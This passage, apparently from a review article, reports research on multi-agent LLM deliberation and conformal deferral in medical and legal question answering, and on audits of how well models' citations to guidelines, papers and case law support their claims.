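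Consultation did not make up for this with better answers. On MedQA, it was less accurate than self-consistency with five samples for all three models: 83.3% against 86.3% for Qwen3-32B, 67.1% against 71.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 90.7% against 91.7% for Llama-3.3-70B, where the difference could be due to chance. On VM14K, the two methods were about equally accurate. Consultation also processed 1.4 to 2.1 times as much text. Taking a plain majority of the first votes requires only four calls, and its accuracy was always within 1.2 percentage points of the final answer's.

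Agreement among the five samples was also the best signal for when to defer, with an AUROC of 74–78 on MedQA and 66–70 on VM14K. Part of self-consistency's lead may come from its higher temperature (0.5 against 0.3). But temperature can't explain the drop between the first and second votes, because the models cast both votes at the same temperature.

### Why agreement lost its value

When the first vote was two to one and the dissenter was right, the dissenter switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59–72% of cases. Wrong dissenters switched only a little more often, in 63–78% of cases. The second vote was therefore unanimous on many questions where the models had originally disagreed. On MedQA, when the second vote was unanimous, the final answer was right 81–94% of the time if the first vote had also been unanimous, but 58–63% of the time if it had been two to one.

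The models could have converged without this loss. Among 100 of Qwen3-32B's two-to-one votes on MedQA, the majority was right in about 60, the dissenter in 28 and no model in 12. If three-quarters of all dissenters switch to the majority's answer, 75 votes become unanimous and about 45 of those answers are right. If only the wrong dissenters switch, 72 votes become unanimous and about 60 of those answers are right, while the majority is wrong in all 28 that stay split. Agreement is nearly as common in the second case, but it is a much better guide to whether the answer is right.

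Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues used the recorded votes to simulate two ways dissenters might switch. They regenerated the second votes 200 times on questions where the models had first split two to one, and left all other votes unchanged. When dissenters switched at the same rate whether they were right or wrong, the AUROC was 54–57, as in the real consultations. When only wrong dissenters switched, which produced about as much unanimity, it was 61–68, close to its level before consultation. The drop in AUROC therefore came from dissenters switching regardless of who was right, rather than from agreement itself.

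The researchers tried two changes to the procedure on VM14K, but neither solved the problem. In one, the specialists read one another's full analyses instead of a summary, and the AUROC still fell from 63 to 55. In the other, three different models played the specialists. Their first votes were unanimous on 40% of questions, and 86% of those unanimous answers were right. After consultation, they were unanimous on 79% of questions, and 74% of those answers were right. Consultation raised the accuracy of the smallest model's votes from 48% to 63% but barely changed the accuracy of the two larger models' votes. The mixed panel's final answers were still 2.2 points less accurate than self-consistency with Qwen3-32B alone.

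The easiest remedy is to record the first votes and use them to decide when to defer. A system can also consult only when those votes differ. This kept accuracy within 0.4 points of the full procedure and reduced the average number of calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7. Another option is to draw five samples and consult only if fewer than four agree. This was generally more accurate than consulting on every question, but it clearly beat self-consistency alone in only one of the six cases.

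The study used exam questions and models well below the current frontier, with 8 to 70 billion parameters and no extended reasoning. Stronger models might be better at recognising when a dissenting model is right. Still, the pattern was very consistent within the study. It recurred in all 30 of the larger medical specialties when the researchers ran two of the models on the full set of 11,094 Vietnamese questions.

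### Lost minority views in other medical systems

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six systems in which models take the roles of a medical team. An automated auditor checked the discussions for ten kinds of failure in 14,400 test cases, some of which included medical images.

In the audit, a wrong majority suppressed a correct minority view in 5.1% of all cases, including cases with no correct minority. This figure is therefore not directly comparable with the results of Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, where the final answer was wrong on 65–78% of the questions that only one specialist had initially answered correctly. The audit's rate was below 4% when a system first combined its agents' views and 17–19% when it did so in a second or third round. Part of that increase may reflect harder cases, if easy ones are settled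 in the first round.

The auditor also found that systems followed an agent because of its title in 29% of cases. In one case, two specialists stuck to one reading of a pelvic scan, but the system adopted the answer of the agent labelled "Radiology" without checking the image again. Agents could also agree only superficially. For example, three agents chose the same option about a cancer's stage while relying on incompatible staging rules, and the summary described this as a difference in terminology. The auditor's figures may be somewhat too high, because it raised 48 false alarms and missed only six failures in 400 instances that medical experts also judged.

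Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a system with longer exchanges. It draws eight answers from one model, and if they differ, it retrieves medical texts and asks again, for up to eight rounds or until all the answers agree. With the small model Qwen3-8B on MedQA, the AUROC of agreement fell from 68 in the first round to 51 at the end. Much of this drop follows from the design, because a system that stops at unanimity nearly always ends with 100% agreement. The system also prompts the model in later rounds to reduce the uncertainty of its answers, which encourages consensus. The number of rounds needed to reach agreement was more informative. Unanimous answers were wrong 13% of the time when agreement came in the first round, compared with 58% when it came in the fourth.

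Even the first votes can't reveal an error that all the samples share. To find such errors, Wang, Wang and Yang had the system search for texts that supported other answers and then asked the question again. Across three medical tests, the majority answer changed in 14–27% of cases where the unanimous answer was wrong and 3–6% of cases where it was right. On MedQA, telling the model to challenge its answer without giving it any texts changed none of the unanimous answers, so the retrieved texts evidently caused the changes. The method is useful for choosing which unanimous answers to check, although it left most of the wrong ones unchanged.

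### Where discussion helped

Some of the best evidence that discussion helps models comes from outside medicine and law. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three and had them exchange very short messages until they agreed. In one task, the models estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar. The average of the three initial estimates was typically off by a factor of 2.8, and the figure the group agreed on was off by a factor of 2.5. Each model's own estimate also improved, from being off by a factor of 3.0 before the discussion to 2.5 after it. Seeing the other models' numbers without discussion helped less.

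Discussion also beat averaging when the models judged machine-learning papers and forecast football results. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing in the tasks where the researchers tried them, which suggests that the gain depends on using different models. But the mixed medical panel shows that variety alone is not enough. The difference may arise because models can move partway towards a better numerical estimate, whereas a dissenter on a multiple-choice question must either keep its answer or adopt the majority's. The study did not test this explanation, or whether agreement after discussion could still be used to identify wrong answers.

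*A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* describes a system in which four "doctor" agents discuss a case under a supervisor. Given the initial information for 302 rare-disease cases, the system ranked the right disease as most likely 34% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-4 alone. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of asking several times. In another design, one of four agents is assigned to spot cognitive biases, such as settling on a diagnosis too early. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* reports that this team did significantly better than human respondents on cases with misleading first impressions. Such a role might counteract conformity by prompting one agent to keep objecting.

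### Deliberating models in law

Legal experiments are fewer and smaller. The most detailed, *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), used 264 yes-or-no questions on the Japanese Civil Code. Each question gives the relevant articles and a statement to check against them. For example, one article makes the legal acts of an adult under guardianship voidable, except for everyday purchases, so the statement that a guardian may cancel a purchase of daily necessities is wrong.

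Three copies of a model debated each question in different expert roles. They either continued until enough of them agreed or stopped after a fixed number of rounds and voted. The table compares the average accuracy of both methods with that of self-consistency.

| Model | Self-consistency | Debate until agreement | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
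| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Debate helped two models, slightly hurt the strongest one and clearly hurt the weakest. The expert role or the prompt, rather than the debate, may explain the gains, because in both successful debates that Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues print, the first agent gave the right answer before any other agent had contributed. Self-consistency was also a weak baseline, because it used only three samples at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little variety among them.

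In one of the failures, discussion turned a correct answer into a wrong one. All three agents at first correctly accepted a statement that a creditor who holds land as security pays the land's management costs "unless the contract provides otherwise". In the second round, one agent objected that the cited article didn't contain this exception, and the other two agreed. More generally, extra rounds lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy, while extra agents raised it a little.

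Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending split votes to a human expert. For mid-sized models, about 70% of unanimous answers were right, compared with 48% of answers after a split vote, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. But with a quarter of the votes split, those figures imply that unanimity predicts correctness with an AUROC of only about 59, not far above the 54–57 for agreement after medical consultations. The models voted after discussion, so a vote taken beforehand might work better.

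Other legal studies provide little evidence on reliability. *Debate-Feedback* (2025), which has models debate the likely outcome of a court case, suggests using two to four debaters and two or three rounds. *SAMVAD* (2025) simulates Indian judicial panels and reports agreement of at least 90%, but on only five cases. Models don't always conform to the group. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a re-enactment of a film about a jury, the usual result was a hung jury, and the model playing the film's dissenting juror failed to persuade the others. Conformity seems to depend on the model and the instructions, so a law firm could not assume that the medical results apply to its own system.

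### Using conformal prediction to consult or defer

A clinic or law firm still has to decide how much certainty is enough to act on an answer. Conformal prediction sets this threshold using cases with known answers. It may give several answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

The method begins by scoring $n$ known cases. The score of a case is 1 minus the probability that the models gave to the right answer, so a high score means that they thought the right answer unlikely. If the acceptable rate of misses is $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest score, where

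$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question $x$, the set contains every answer $y$ whose score would not exceed the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - P(y \mid x) \le \hat q\,\}$$

Suppose a law firm has 19 past questions and accepts a miss rate of 10%. Then $k$ is 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.7, the set keeps every answer with a probability of at least 30%. For the veterans' appeal, the models might give 60 days a probability of 55%, 30 days 40% and 90 days 5%. The set would then contain 60 and 30 days, so the question would go to a lawyer. If 60 days had a probability of 90%, it would be the only answer in the set and the system could give it directly.

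The guarantee assumes that the new question is of the same kind as the 19 old ones, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the models' probabilities are badly calibrated, though poor probabilities lead to larger sets.

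The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases could have arrived in any order without changing the odds. A new statute or treatment guideline can violate this assumption. For instance, past hepatitis B cases scored under the 2015 guideline would not guarantee coverage for patients treated under the 2024 one. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so sets could contain the right answer 99% of the time for routine questions and much less often for unusual ones. It doesn't mean that when a set contains only one answer, that answer is right 90% of the time.

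*ConfAgents* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of answers left in the set to decide when to consult. The system gives the answer if only one remains, and if several remain, specialist agents search a medical manual for evidence about them. With the model DeepSeek-V3 on MedQA, the system was right 75.7% of the time and took 66 seconds per question, while the most accurate rival system was right 71.4% of the time and took 141 seconds. The gain in accuracy may come more from the manual than from the consultation. The system also builds a separate calibration set for each question from the most similar known cases. This may make the threshold more relevant, but the standard guarantee doesn't cover cases chosen to resemble the new one.

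*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of a set of possible answers to decide when to defer to a human. Three different models answered ten-option MMLU-Pro questions, then read summaries of one another's reasoning and answered again over three more rounds. The software averaged the models' stated probabilities and built sets with a target rate of 5% for leaving out the correct answer. Across eight subjects, the models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 24% of the questions on which they had initially disagreed, and the rate was highest in law.

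| Result | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed questions that ended in a unanimous wrong answer | 35% | 32% |
| Average set size before discussion | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Average set size after discussion | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Wrong unanimous answers with more than one option in the set | 98% | 88% |
| Right unanimous answers with more than one option in the set | 96% | 69% |

The sets contained the right answer about 96% of the time in both subjects, as intended, but in law they were too large to be much help. Discussion barely changed their average size, and in health it made them slightly larger. After discussion, a legal set had to include any option with an average probability of at least 0.3%, compared with 2% before, because the models had nearly ruled out the right answer on some of the known questions.

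On legal questions, the method flagged almost every unanimous answer, right or wrong, so nearly every question would have gone to a lawyer. Only 6% of the questions ever reached a set with a single answer. Those settled before the last round were answered correctly 90% of the time, compared with 68% when the system stopped as soon as the models agreed, but the 90% is based on about 30 questions.

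Simpler rules found errors about as well as conformal sets did. Across all eight subjects, conformal sets flagged 82% of the wrong unanimous answers, and rules that defer when the models' average probabilities look too uncertain flagged 79–80%, with a similar number of false alarms. Unlike these rules, a conformal set also provides the coverage guarantee and a list of the options that a physician or lawyer should still consider.

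## Audits of the sources cited in medical answers

When every model on a panel gives the same wrong answer, comparing their votes won't reveal the error, but checking the answer against its cited sources might. A long medical answer can contain a dozen claims, and few readers will check them all, so researchers have automated the checking and ask doctors or other readers to review a sample of the automated results. In recent audits, the better models cite real, relevant text for nearly every claim, but the text often supports only part of what they write.

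### Splitting an answer and matching it with its sources

SourceCheckup, an early automated audit, generates questions like those people post on medical forums and collects a model's answers and sources. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, the software breaks each answer into separate statements, and a judge model checks each one against the sources.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the framework from *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* to test seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers lacked full support from their sources, which sometimes contradicted them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

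The two GPT-4o figures imply that unsupported statements cluster in the same answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but just over half were. The study appeared in April 2025 and its models are several generations old, so its figures are more useful as a baseline than as a guide to current models.

A single support rate does not distinguish between missing citations and useless ones. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, therefore measure both. Their judge gives a score $A$ of 1 if the cited text supports the whole statement, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 otherwise. Citation recall is the share of the $n$ statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of the $m$ citations that support at least part of their statement:

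$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,[A(s_i, C_i) = 1], \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c \in C_i}[A(s_i, c) > 0]$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of citations for statement $s_i$, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A hypothetical answer about pregnancy and high blood pressure shows how the two differ.

| Statement | Citations | Support |
|---|---|---|
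| Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia, and treatment starts at 12 weeks. | A (lower risk), B (starting week) | each in part, together in full |
| The dose is 81 mg a day until delivery. | C (dose only) | in part |
| Calcium helps women who get too little of it. | D (a study of bone density) | none |
| Blood pressure needs regular checks. | none | none |

Only the first statement has full support, so recall is 25%. Three of the four citations help, so precision is 75%. The usual summary, F1, is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 37.5%. Citation C counts in full towards precision even though it leaves out how long treatment lasts. An answer could therefore have perfect precision even if none of its statements were fully supported.

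The way a system finds its citations greatly affects their quality. On yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test, GPT-4o's citations had a recall of 54% and a precision of 57% when it received retrieved documents and cited them as it wrote. When it answered from memory and the software then searched for papers to match each statement, recall was 80% and precision 81%. Combining the two methods gave a recall of 85% and a precision of 84%. For a smaller model, keyword search found better citations than search by meaning (a recall of 78% against 66%). For a claim about chlorotoxin, the search by meaning returned a paper on calitoxin, a different toxin.

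A citation also does not prove that the model used the source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a retrieval-augmented model. They found that whether the model adds a citation does not always reflect where it got the statement.

### How well judge models agree with people

All these figures depend on the judge model. Researchers usually compare its verdicts with human ones by means of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

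$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

In the tests by Wang, Tan and colleagues, doctors agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.83 on whether the citations fully supported a statement and 0.66 on whether a single citation helped. The highest values for judge models were 0.62 and 0.54, from two small general models, while GPT-4o reached about 0.41 on both tasks. Two small medical models scored below 0.3, so medical training does not guarantee that a model will judge citations well.

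Later judges have done better. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, two of the authors labeled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had a kappa of 0.86 with one and 0.81 with the other, about the same as the two had with each other (0.85). It compared single claims with short quotations, which is probably easier than comparing them with whole abstracts. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians checked 300 claims, and GPT-5.5 agreed with their verdicts on 91% of them (kappa 0.82).

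The remaining disagreements arise mostly because the judge is stricter than the human annotators. In the 70 cases that Zhang's annotators labelled, the judge disagreed with an annotator 14 times in all, and each time the annotator found more support in the source. *MedAgent-R1* traces much of the difference to claims that require one step of medical inference. For example, the source may advise against a drug when a measure of kidney function is below 30, and the claim may be that a patient at 72 needs no change of dose. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences, and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. The stricter standard may suit patients better, since they may not be able to make the inference themselves.

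### From a claim to an exact quotation

A reader given only a link to a long guideline has to find the relevant sentence. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a system, based on four guidelines, that requires a short, exact quotation for every clinical claim. They tested it with 14 models and 222 questions. For each of 74 guideline subsections, GPT-4o-mini wrote a direct question, a patient case and a question about how to discuss the options with a patient. Every model received the same retrieved sections, so differences in search could not affect the comparison.

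The audit checks in turn whether each claim has a citation, whether at least one quotation appears in the cited section, whether the quotations support at least part of the claim, and whether they support all of it. A quotation still counts if it differs from the section only in formatting or marked omissions. The table gives the percentage of each model's claims that passed each check. The last column also counts claims for which a second search found the missing evidence.

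| Model | Citation | Exact quotation | At least partial support | Full support | Full support after second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 99 | 78 | 93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 76 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74 | 92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 98 | 97 | 72 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 100 | 99 | 67 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 97 | 96 | 60 | 93 |
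| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99 | 98 | 98 | 59 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 37 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 | 95 | 94 | 36 | 86 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92 | 90 | 89 | 36 | 82 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 33 | 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75 | 57 | 47 | 25 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66 | 55 | 51 | 21 | 43 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50 | 36 | 32 | 13 | 29 |

Many claims from the three lowest-ranked models failed the first two checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 misquoted the guidelines in 31% of its citations and often ended with an uncited summary. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, but the audit credits a citation only to the nearest claim before it. If a citation could cover up to five claims, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's claims with a citation would rise from 50% to 86%.

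All of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the guidelines, and 98.0% of its 658 claims had at least one quotation. However, the quotations often did not cover everything in a claim. They fully supported only 244 claims (37.1%), partly supported another 399, and did not support two at all.

In one answer, Opus 5 recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose but not the starting week, so it only partly supported the claim. Opus 5's quotations fell short for 401 claims, and in 347 of them the model had likewise added details that the quotation didn't cover. In 40 others, it made a recommendation stronger than the source did, for example by turning "should" into "must". It also applied nine recommendations to too many patients and presented five associations as causes. These 54 cases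 may matter more to a clinician, because a longer quotation would not correct the claim.

Longer claims explain some of the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, because they contain more details to support. Opus 5 wrote far more claims of at least 35 words than GPT-5.4 did. But even for claims under 25 words, its quotations fully supported only 59%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4, and the difference was larger for longer claims. Among claims with exact quotations, the support rate was 38% for Opus 5 and 77% for GPT-5.4. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4, its rate would have risen to about 45%.

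The prompt also affected the results, because it asked for a short quotation. When the researchers asked instead for a quotation that supported every point, the share of fully supported claims rose to 54% for Opus 5, 88% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5-mini. Part of Opus 5's increase may be chance, since it reached 43% in each of two repeat runs with the original prompt. The judge's strictness also lowered the score. The human annotators would have upgraded four or five of the 30 claims that the judge rated partly supported, and at that rate Opus 5's 37% would become roughly 45–47%. Neither correction comes close to closing the gap between how often quotations are accurate and how often they support the whole claim.

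Most of the missing evidence was in text that the model had already read. In the second search, DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the retrieved sections for a passage supporting the unsupported part of each claim. Software then checked that the passage appeared in those sections. This recovered 316 of Opus 5's claims and raised the supported share to 85.1%. A second search could therefore complete many citations without changing the answer. But the 85.1% may be too high, because the software confirmed only that the passages existed, and the study reports no human check of whether they filled the gaps.

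These conditions favoured the models, since every question had an answer in the guidelines. The results also cannot be compared directly with SourceCheckup's, because a whole web page can support a claim that a short quotation does not.

A harder test found the same pattern with whole papers. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three open models worked on unsolved biomedical research questions. Nearly all the citations from two of the models existed, while the third, GLM-5.1, invented more of its citations, mainly clinical-trial registration numbers. Of the 4,649 citations that existed, 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it and 16% did not support it at all. A second judge put the last figure at 11%. The study detected no relation between citing the wrong paper and how well the rest of the answer was supported, so a reader could not use one to judge the other.

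### Correcting an answer one fact at a time

An audit can also become part of the system that writes the answer. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built such a system on cancer guidelines, with GPT-4o doing all the writing and judging:

1. The model writes an answer from retrieved guideline passages.
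2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, the smallest statements that someone can check on their own.
3. For each fact, the software retrieves the seven most similar passages, and the model labels the fact true or false.
4. The model rewrites each false fact and checks it again, for up to three rounds.
5. It rewrites the full answer with the corrected facts.

Suppose the answer recommends six months of the drug trastuzumab for a woman with HER2-positive breast cancer. The model would separate the choice of drug from the length of treatment. It would find support for the drug but might retrieve a passage that recommends one year of treatment, in which case it would correct only the length. The question also counts as a source, because no guideline could confirm facts about a particular patient.

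The fresh search in step 3 worked better than reusing the original passages, which might lack the evidence that would expose an error. Repeating the true-or-false verdict and combining the results slightly improved the overall score but missed more false facts. This fits the earlier evidence on self-consistency, where extra samples often repeated a model's error.

Medical experts checked the results on four sets of questions. The researchers had used the first set to choose the prompts, so its figures are probably too favourable.

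| Result | Prostate cancer (used for tuning) | Prostate and breast cancer | Real tumour-board cases | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| False facts that the system flagged | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Flagged facts that were really false | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers that improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 8% |
| Answers that got worse | 8% | 0% | 8% | 3% |

Outside the tuning set, the system's flags were fairly reliable signs of an error, but it missed about half of the false facts, so the absence of a flag was only weak evidence that a statement was correct. Answers improved most on the tumour-board cases, which came from meetings where specialists discuss real patients. The guidelines had no ready-made answer for these cases, so there was more to correct. That result comes from 40 cases rated by one medically trained scientist under supervision.

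The study's abstract also mentions a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%, which another model, MedGemma 27B, reached on the tuning questions. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 0% to 50%, and hallucinations made up at most 2% of its facts, so each percentage is based on only a few cases.

The ratings also show that kappa can be misleading when errors are rare. On the second set, all four physicians agreed in 85% of cases, but kappa was only 0.16. If two raters each called 95% of facts correct, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so 92% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.16. In the check of Zhang's judge, which used a more even mix of verdicts, 91% agreement gave a kappa of 0.86.

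It is less clear that checking each fact is the best way to improve an answer. Vladika and colleagues compared it with self-refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. On AMEGA, a test of adherence to guidelines, GPT-4o's score rose from 25.4 to 26.5 with fact-checking and to 28.3 with self-refine. The small Llama 3.2 3B gained much more from fact-checking, rising from 20.2 to 24.6, compared with 21.0 with self-refine. Recent Gemini models gained about equally from both. The stronger argument for fact-checking is that it links each fact to a passage, and a later trial tested this display with clinicians. The right passage ranked first 75% of the time and among the top three 92% of the time. The whole process used about ten times as much text as the original answer.

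Better training might reduce the number of claims that need correction. *MedAgent-R1* compares a model trained only to reach correct outcomes with one also trained to cite evidence faithfully. Physicians found that the evidence did not support 30% of the sampled claims from the first model and 5% of those from the second. The sample deliberately included many suspect claims, so these are not the models' usual error rates.

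### Small judges for large audits

Checking millions of claims with large models is expensive, so Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, trained two models with only 3 billion parameters to do it. GPT-4o-mini wrote two claims for each of a million biomedical papers, one that the paper supported and one that it refuted. The researchers paired the claims with related papers and had three larger models vote on the degree of support, from strong contradiction to strong agreement. They then trained the small models on 1.5 million of these examples.

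To check the labels, three annotators with biomedical training rated 100 examples separately and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The labels matched this consensus exactly in 74 cases, while the annotators' first ratings matched it in 54, 57 and 69. With only three categories (support, neutral and contradiction), the labels matched in 87 cases and the annotators' first ratings in 73 to 78. The sample was small and may have been easier than average, because it included only examples on which the voting models had reached a consensus.

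On five tests totaling 14,274 claims, the small models were right 73% of the time, up from 51% before training. GPT-5 and other large models scored 72–74%. All of these scores may have been close to the highest that the tests' labels allow. Two reviewers examined 200 of the small models' errors and judged that in 139, the model's verdict was also acceptable or the claim was badly written.

Jin and colleagues then used one of the small judges to check GPT-4o's and GPT-5's answers to 40 medical questions under seven instructions for formatting citations. When the models were told to give PubMed identification numbers, every number led to a real paper, so a check for fabricated citations would have passed them all. But 96% of the papers GPT-4o cited and 86% of those GPT-5 cited did not support any part of the claim. PubMed numbers its papers in sequence, so a made-up number can easily belong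 to an unrelated paper.

With conventional citation styles, the software could match 45–83% of the citations to a paper, and 43–56% of the matched papers did not support the claim. GPT-5 made 19 to 36 claims per answer, compared with 5 to 7 for GPT-4o, but had a similar misattribution rate. Its longer answers therefore contained more supported claims and more unsupported ones.

Jin and colleagues ran the same judge on about 57,000 pairs of statements and citations from human-written clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. It flagged about 5% as contradictions. Two annotators reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32, more than half of which concerned how well a treatment works. One guideline reported that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, while the cited trial had found no lasting benefit in that period. Because about two-thirds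 of the reviewed flags were not confirmed, the judge can help choose what an expert should read but cannot replace the expert. It was also given only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed evidence in the full papers.

### Full support from a poor source

The audit by Zhang and colleagues would pass an answer whose every detail is supported by the 2015 hepatitis B guideline, even if the 2024 guideline had changed that advice. They acknowledge this limit and add that a claim without full support may still be right. Their collection includes a heart-disease guideline from 2019 alongside others from 2025 and 2026, so a model could quote an older recommendation where a newer one exists. This is more likely when a model answers from memory. Wang, Tan and colleagues found that all the references GPT-4o cited from memory predated 2018.

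Citation scores can also stay high when the answers are poor. On PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts, GPT-4o was right 51% of the time when it answered from memory. The software then searched a database of 24.6 million documents for support, and citation recall was 76% and precision 82%. When GPT-4o read retrieved papers before answering, accuracy was 25 points higher, at 76%, but recall was only 9 points higher, at 85%, and precision 7 points higher, at 89%. In such a large database, a search can often find a paper that supports some part of a wrong answer.

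Even a current source may be weak. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites research showing that AI search engines favour news and business sites. Scientific papers can also contain unreliable references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that a check of 97.1 million references found 4,046 fabricated ones. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. That share is still small, but the rate was highest in review articles, which readers often rely on to summarise the evidence.

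Peng and Feng argue that checking whether a source is adequate should include checking its study design, date, population and institutional authority. Software could compare dates and look for a newer edition of a guideline. It is harder to decide whether a trial in younger adults applies to an 85-year-old with kidney disease. Jin and colleagues' judge does not assess study design, risk of bias or whether a result applies to other patients, so it could rate a small, flawed trial and a large, careful one as equally good support for the same claim.

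## Audits of the authorities cited in legal answers

Medical audits mainly check whether a source exists and supports the claim. A legal citation has more parts to check. For example, "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)" gives the parties, the volume and first page of the printed report, the page relied on, the court and the year. The sentence before the citation usually makes a claim about what the court decided. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) divides the errors AI has introduced in American court filings into five types.

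| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A plaintiff cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case. |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. |
| Wrong page | A citation points to page 511 of a volume, but the support is on page 514. |
| Misquotation | A plaintiff quoted a sentence about courts' power to police themselves from *Chambers v. NASCO*, which does not contain it. |
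| Misstated holding | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact defamatory words, which the case does not discuss. |

The wrong-page example comes from the researchers' test set and the others from real filings. A database lookup can expose a non-existent case or a mismatched name, but someone has to read the decision to find the other three errors. These errors are common in practice. Demir notes that a real authority did not support the claim in 933 of the 2,203 court matters on one public tracker.

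### How often models cite the wrong authority

Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models make fewer errors by taking filings with invented citations and reconstructing prompts that could have produced those citations. They gave 92 such prompts to eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025, each of which had been the default for free users. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked these up in Westlaw, a commercial database, and CourtListener, a free one.

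About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models did not exist or had the wrong name. The rate fell to a low of 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one such error at GPT-4o's rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's.

Newer models also cite more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did, and the cases are less famous, which makes them harder to check. Obscurity does not obviously explain the increase in errors, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases.

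GPT-5.1 is the newest model in the experiment. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 models and all Claude and Gemini models remain untested on these prompts, so the results show that progress was uneven but not how often current models invent cases. The rates may be higher than for ordinary requests because the prompts came from filings already known to contain errors, but they exclude wrong page numbers, misquotations and misstated holdings.

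Language models may cite real but unsuitable sources far more often than invented ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports an audit of 5,140 numbered legal provisions that 15 models cited in written answers to 350 questions. Only 53.2% of the citations were correct. Another 45.2% named a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% named one that did not exist. Checking only whether each provision existed would have missed about 97% of the bad citations. In the full set of written answers, how well an answer addressed the question was almost unrelated to correctness (a correlation of 0.08), so readers could not have relied on that either.

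GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, while Nemotron 49B got 23.1%. All the models answered from memory, so access to a legal database might have helped. GPT-5.4's lead may be somewhat exaggerated because it also classified the citations, and a mistaken belief about Colombian law could cause it to make an error in its answer and then miss that error when classifying.

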